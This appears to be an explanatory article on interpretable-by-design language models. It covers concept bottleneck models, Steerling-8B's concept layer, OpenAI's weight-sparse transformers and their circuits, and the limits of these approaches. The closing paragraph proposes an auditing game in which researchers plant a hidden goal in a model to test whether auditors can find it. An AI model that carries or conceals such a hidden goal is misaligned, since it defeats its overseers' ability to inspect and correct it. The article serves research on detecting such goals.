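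In language, the effect of a word depends heavily on the words around it, so a model that only adds up the words' separate effects works poorly. In *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, Gao, Meng and colleagues (2026) write that models built to be transparent have typically lacked the expressive power for complex language tasks, but they think recent designs have reduced the conflict between readability and performance.

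*Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models* (Yang, 2026) gives a reason to expect some conflict to remain. Giving every concept its own direction would rule out superposition, so the network could represent far fewer concepts. The argument depends on networks relying on superposition, which Cammarata's work on neurons calls into question. A wider network would also have more directions available, so complete readability may be possible but take more computing resources.

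### Models that answer through named concepts

Suppose a concept bottleneck model, which computes its answer only from named concepts, scores an X-ray for arthritis with

severity = 2 × (bone spurs) + 3 × (narrowed joint).

If the model assigns 1 to bone spurs and 0.5 to joint narrowing, the severity is 3.5. A radiologist who sees no narrowing can change the 0.5 to 0, and the severity falls to 2. The concepts are part of the computation, so such a change is certain to change the severity.

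The main drawbacks of this design are that someone must label the training images with the concepts and that the model can't use evidence the list of concepts leaves out. Many later designs therefore add a second path for unlabelled information. This recovers some accuracy, but the named concepts then explain only part of the answer. Developers also have to train the model to keep information about the named concepts out of the second path, because the model could otherwise bypass those concepts.

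Guide Labs, which builds interpretable AI models, has applied the idea to Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. Madsen and colleagues described it in August 2026. No suitable list of concepts existed, so they used software to extract hundreds of millions of tags from documents, merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, and labelled over a trillion tokens of text.

Steerling's concept layer sits between an ordinary transformer and the final matrix that produces the logits. If it splits the final vector h into named concepts with strengths s and directions d, plus a remainder r, the logit of a token with output vector w is

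h·w = s₁(d₁·w) + s₂(d₂·w) + … + r·w.

For example, a logit of 5 might consist of 3 from a concept for contracts, 1 from a concept for English law and 1 from the remainder. The sum is exact, and increasing or decreasing a concept's strength steers the model.

The concept layer makes up 4% of Steerling's weights. The model scored within about 10% of the average benchmark results of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. In experiments covering a thousandfold range of computation, Madsen and colleagues found that adding concepts reduced performance only slightly, and that the reduction did not grow with scale. Larger models also predicted the concepts more accurately and sent more of their output through them.

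This is good evidence that a model can include a concept layer without giving up much, at least up to this size. It is weaker evidence that the whole model becomes easier to understand as it grows, because the measurements cover only the concept layer. The transformer below it does most of the computation and isn't divided into named steps.

### Networks with very few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the computation itself readable. They trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had only a few input and output connections, which makes the network less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

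The researchers tested their models on 20 simple choices, such as whether to end a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit with an average loss of 0.15, equivalent to a typical probability of 86% for the right answer. They replaced every other part of the network with its average activation over the training text. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same prediction loss. Removing only the circuits severely damaged performance.

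The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and nine connections:

1. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text, where it makes the matching mark more likely.

The two neurons and the parts of the head that the circuit uses have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so even a complete explanation of how the circuit does this task doesn't cover everything these parts do.

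Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text and compares the result with a threshold. Two opening brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but the same two among 40 tokens give 0.05. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way, so explaining a sparse model can reveal a weakness that ordinary models share.

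For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes circuits smaller but predictions worse. Wider models improve this tradeoff, but Gao and colleagues have found it difficult to keep them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They call sparse models extremely inefficient to train and run, and think they are unlikely ever to match the leading models. The comparison of circuits at equal prediction loss doesn't include the extra computation that sparse models need.

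The researchers also tried training a sparse model to imitate an existing dense one, with learned maps that translate activations between the two. This could let people study a small part of a model they already use. But each map resembles a sparse autoencoder, so the approach brings back translation errors.

### Do readable networks still need post-hoc study?

OpenAI's researchers needed post-hoc methods to understand even their sparse models. They searched for circuits after training, tested the parts with activation patching, and spent about a day on each of the three circuits they explained by hand. They had chosen circuits that looked simple. Leo Gao acknowledges that randomly chosen neurons and connections are generally much harder to interpret than those in the circuits. Under Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's strict test, 85% of the nonzero weights they sampled in OpenAI's model had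 no reliable description.

Yang argues that a single readable layer isn't enough to trace a bad output to the computation that caused it. If Steerling gives bad legal advice, for example, its concept layer may show that a concept for contracts contributed, but not why the model activated that concept. Yang proposes several readable checkpoints between input and output, using symbols with fixed meanings. These would reveal more of the computation, but nobody has built a set of symbols broad enough for a general-purpose language model.

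Madsen and colleagues answer part of this objection in their case against post-hoc methods. A probe may find information that a model never uses, whereas the directions in Steerling's concept layer are part of how it computes an answer. Steerling can also link its outputs to training data, which could help developers find where a mistake came from.

But a concept can affect the output and still have a misleading name. For example, if most training texts about contracts were written in formal English, a concept labelled "contracts" might partly represent formality. Researchers therefore need to test concept names on new text in the same way as the names of sparse autoencoder features.

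When Google DeepMind's team changed course in 2025, it saw no sign that readable designs would become efficient enough for leading models. Steerling weakens that claim for concept layers, which add little overhead because they leave most of the network unchanged. Weight sparsity exposes individual steps of the computation, but it still takes far too much computing power for large models. An auditing game could test how useful a concept layer is. Researchers would plant the same hidden goal in a model with a concept layer and in an ordinary model of similar ability, then compare how often a team that hasn't been told the goal finds it in each.
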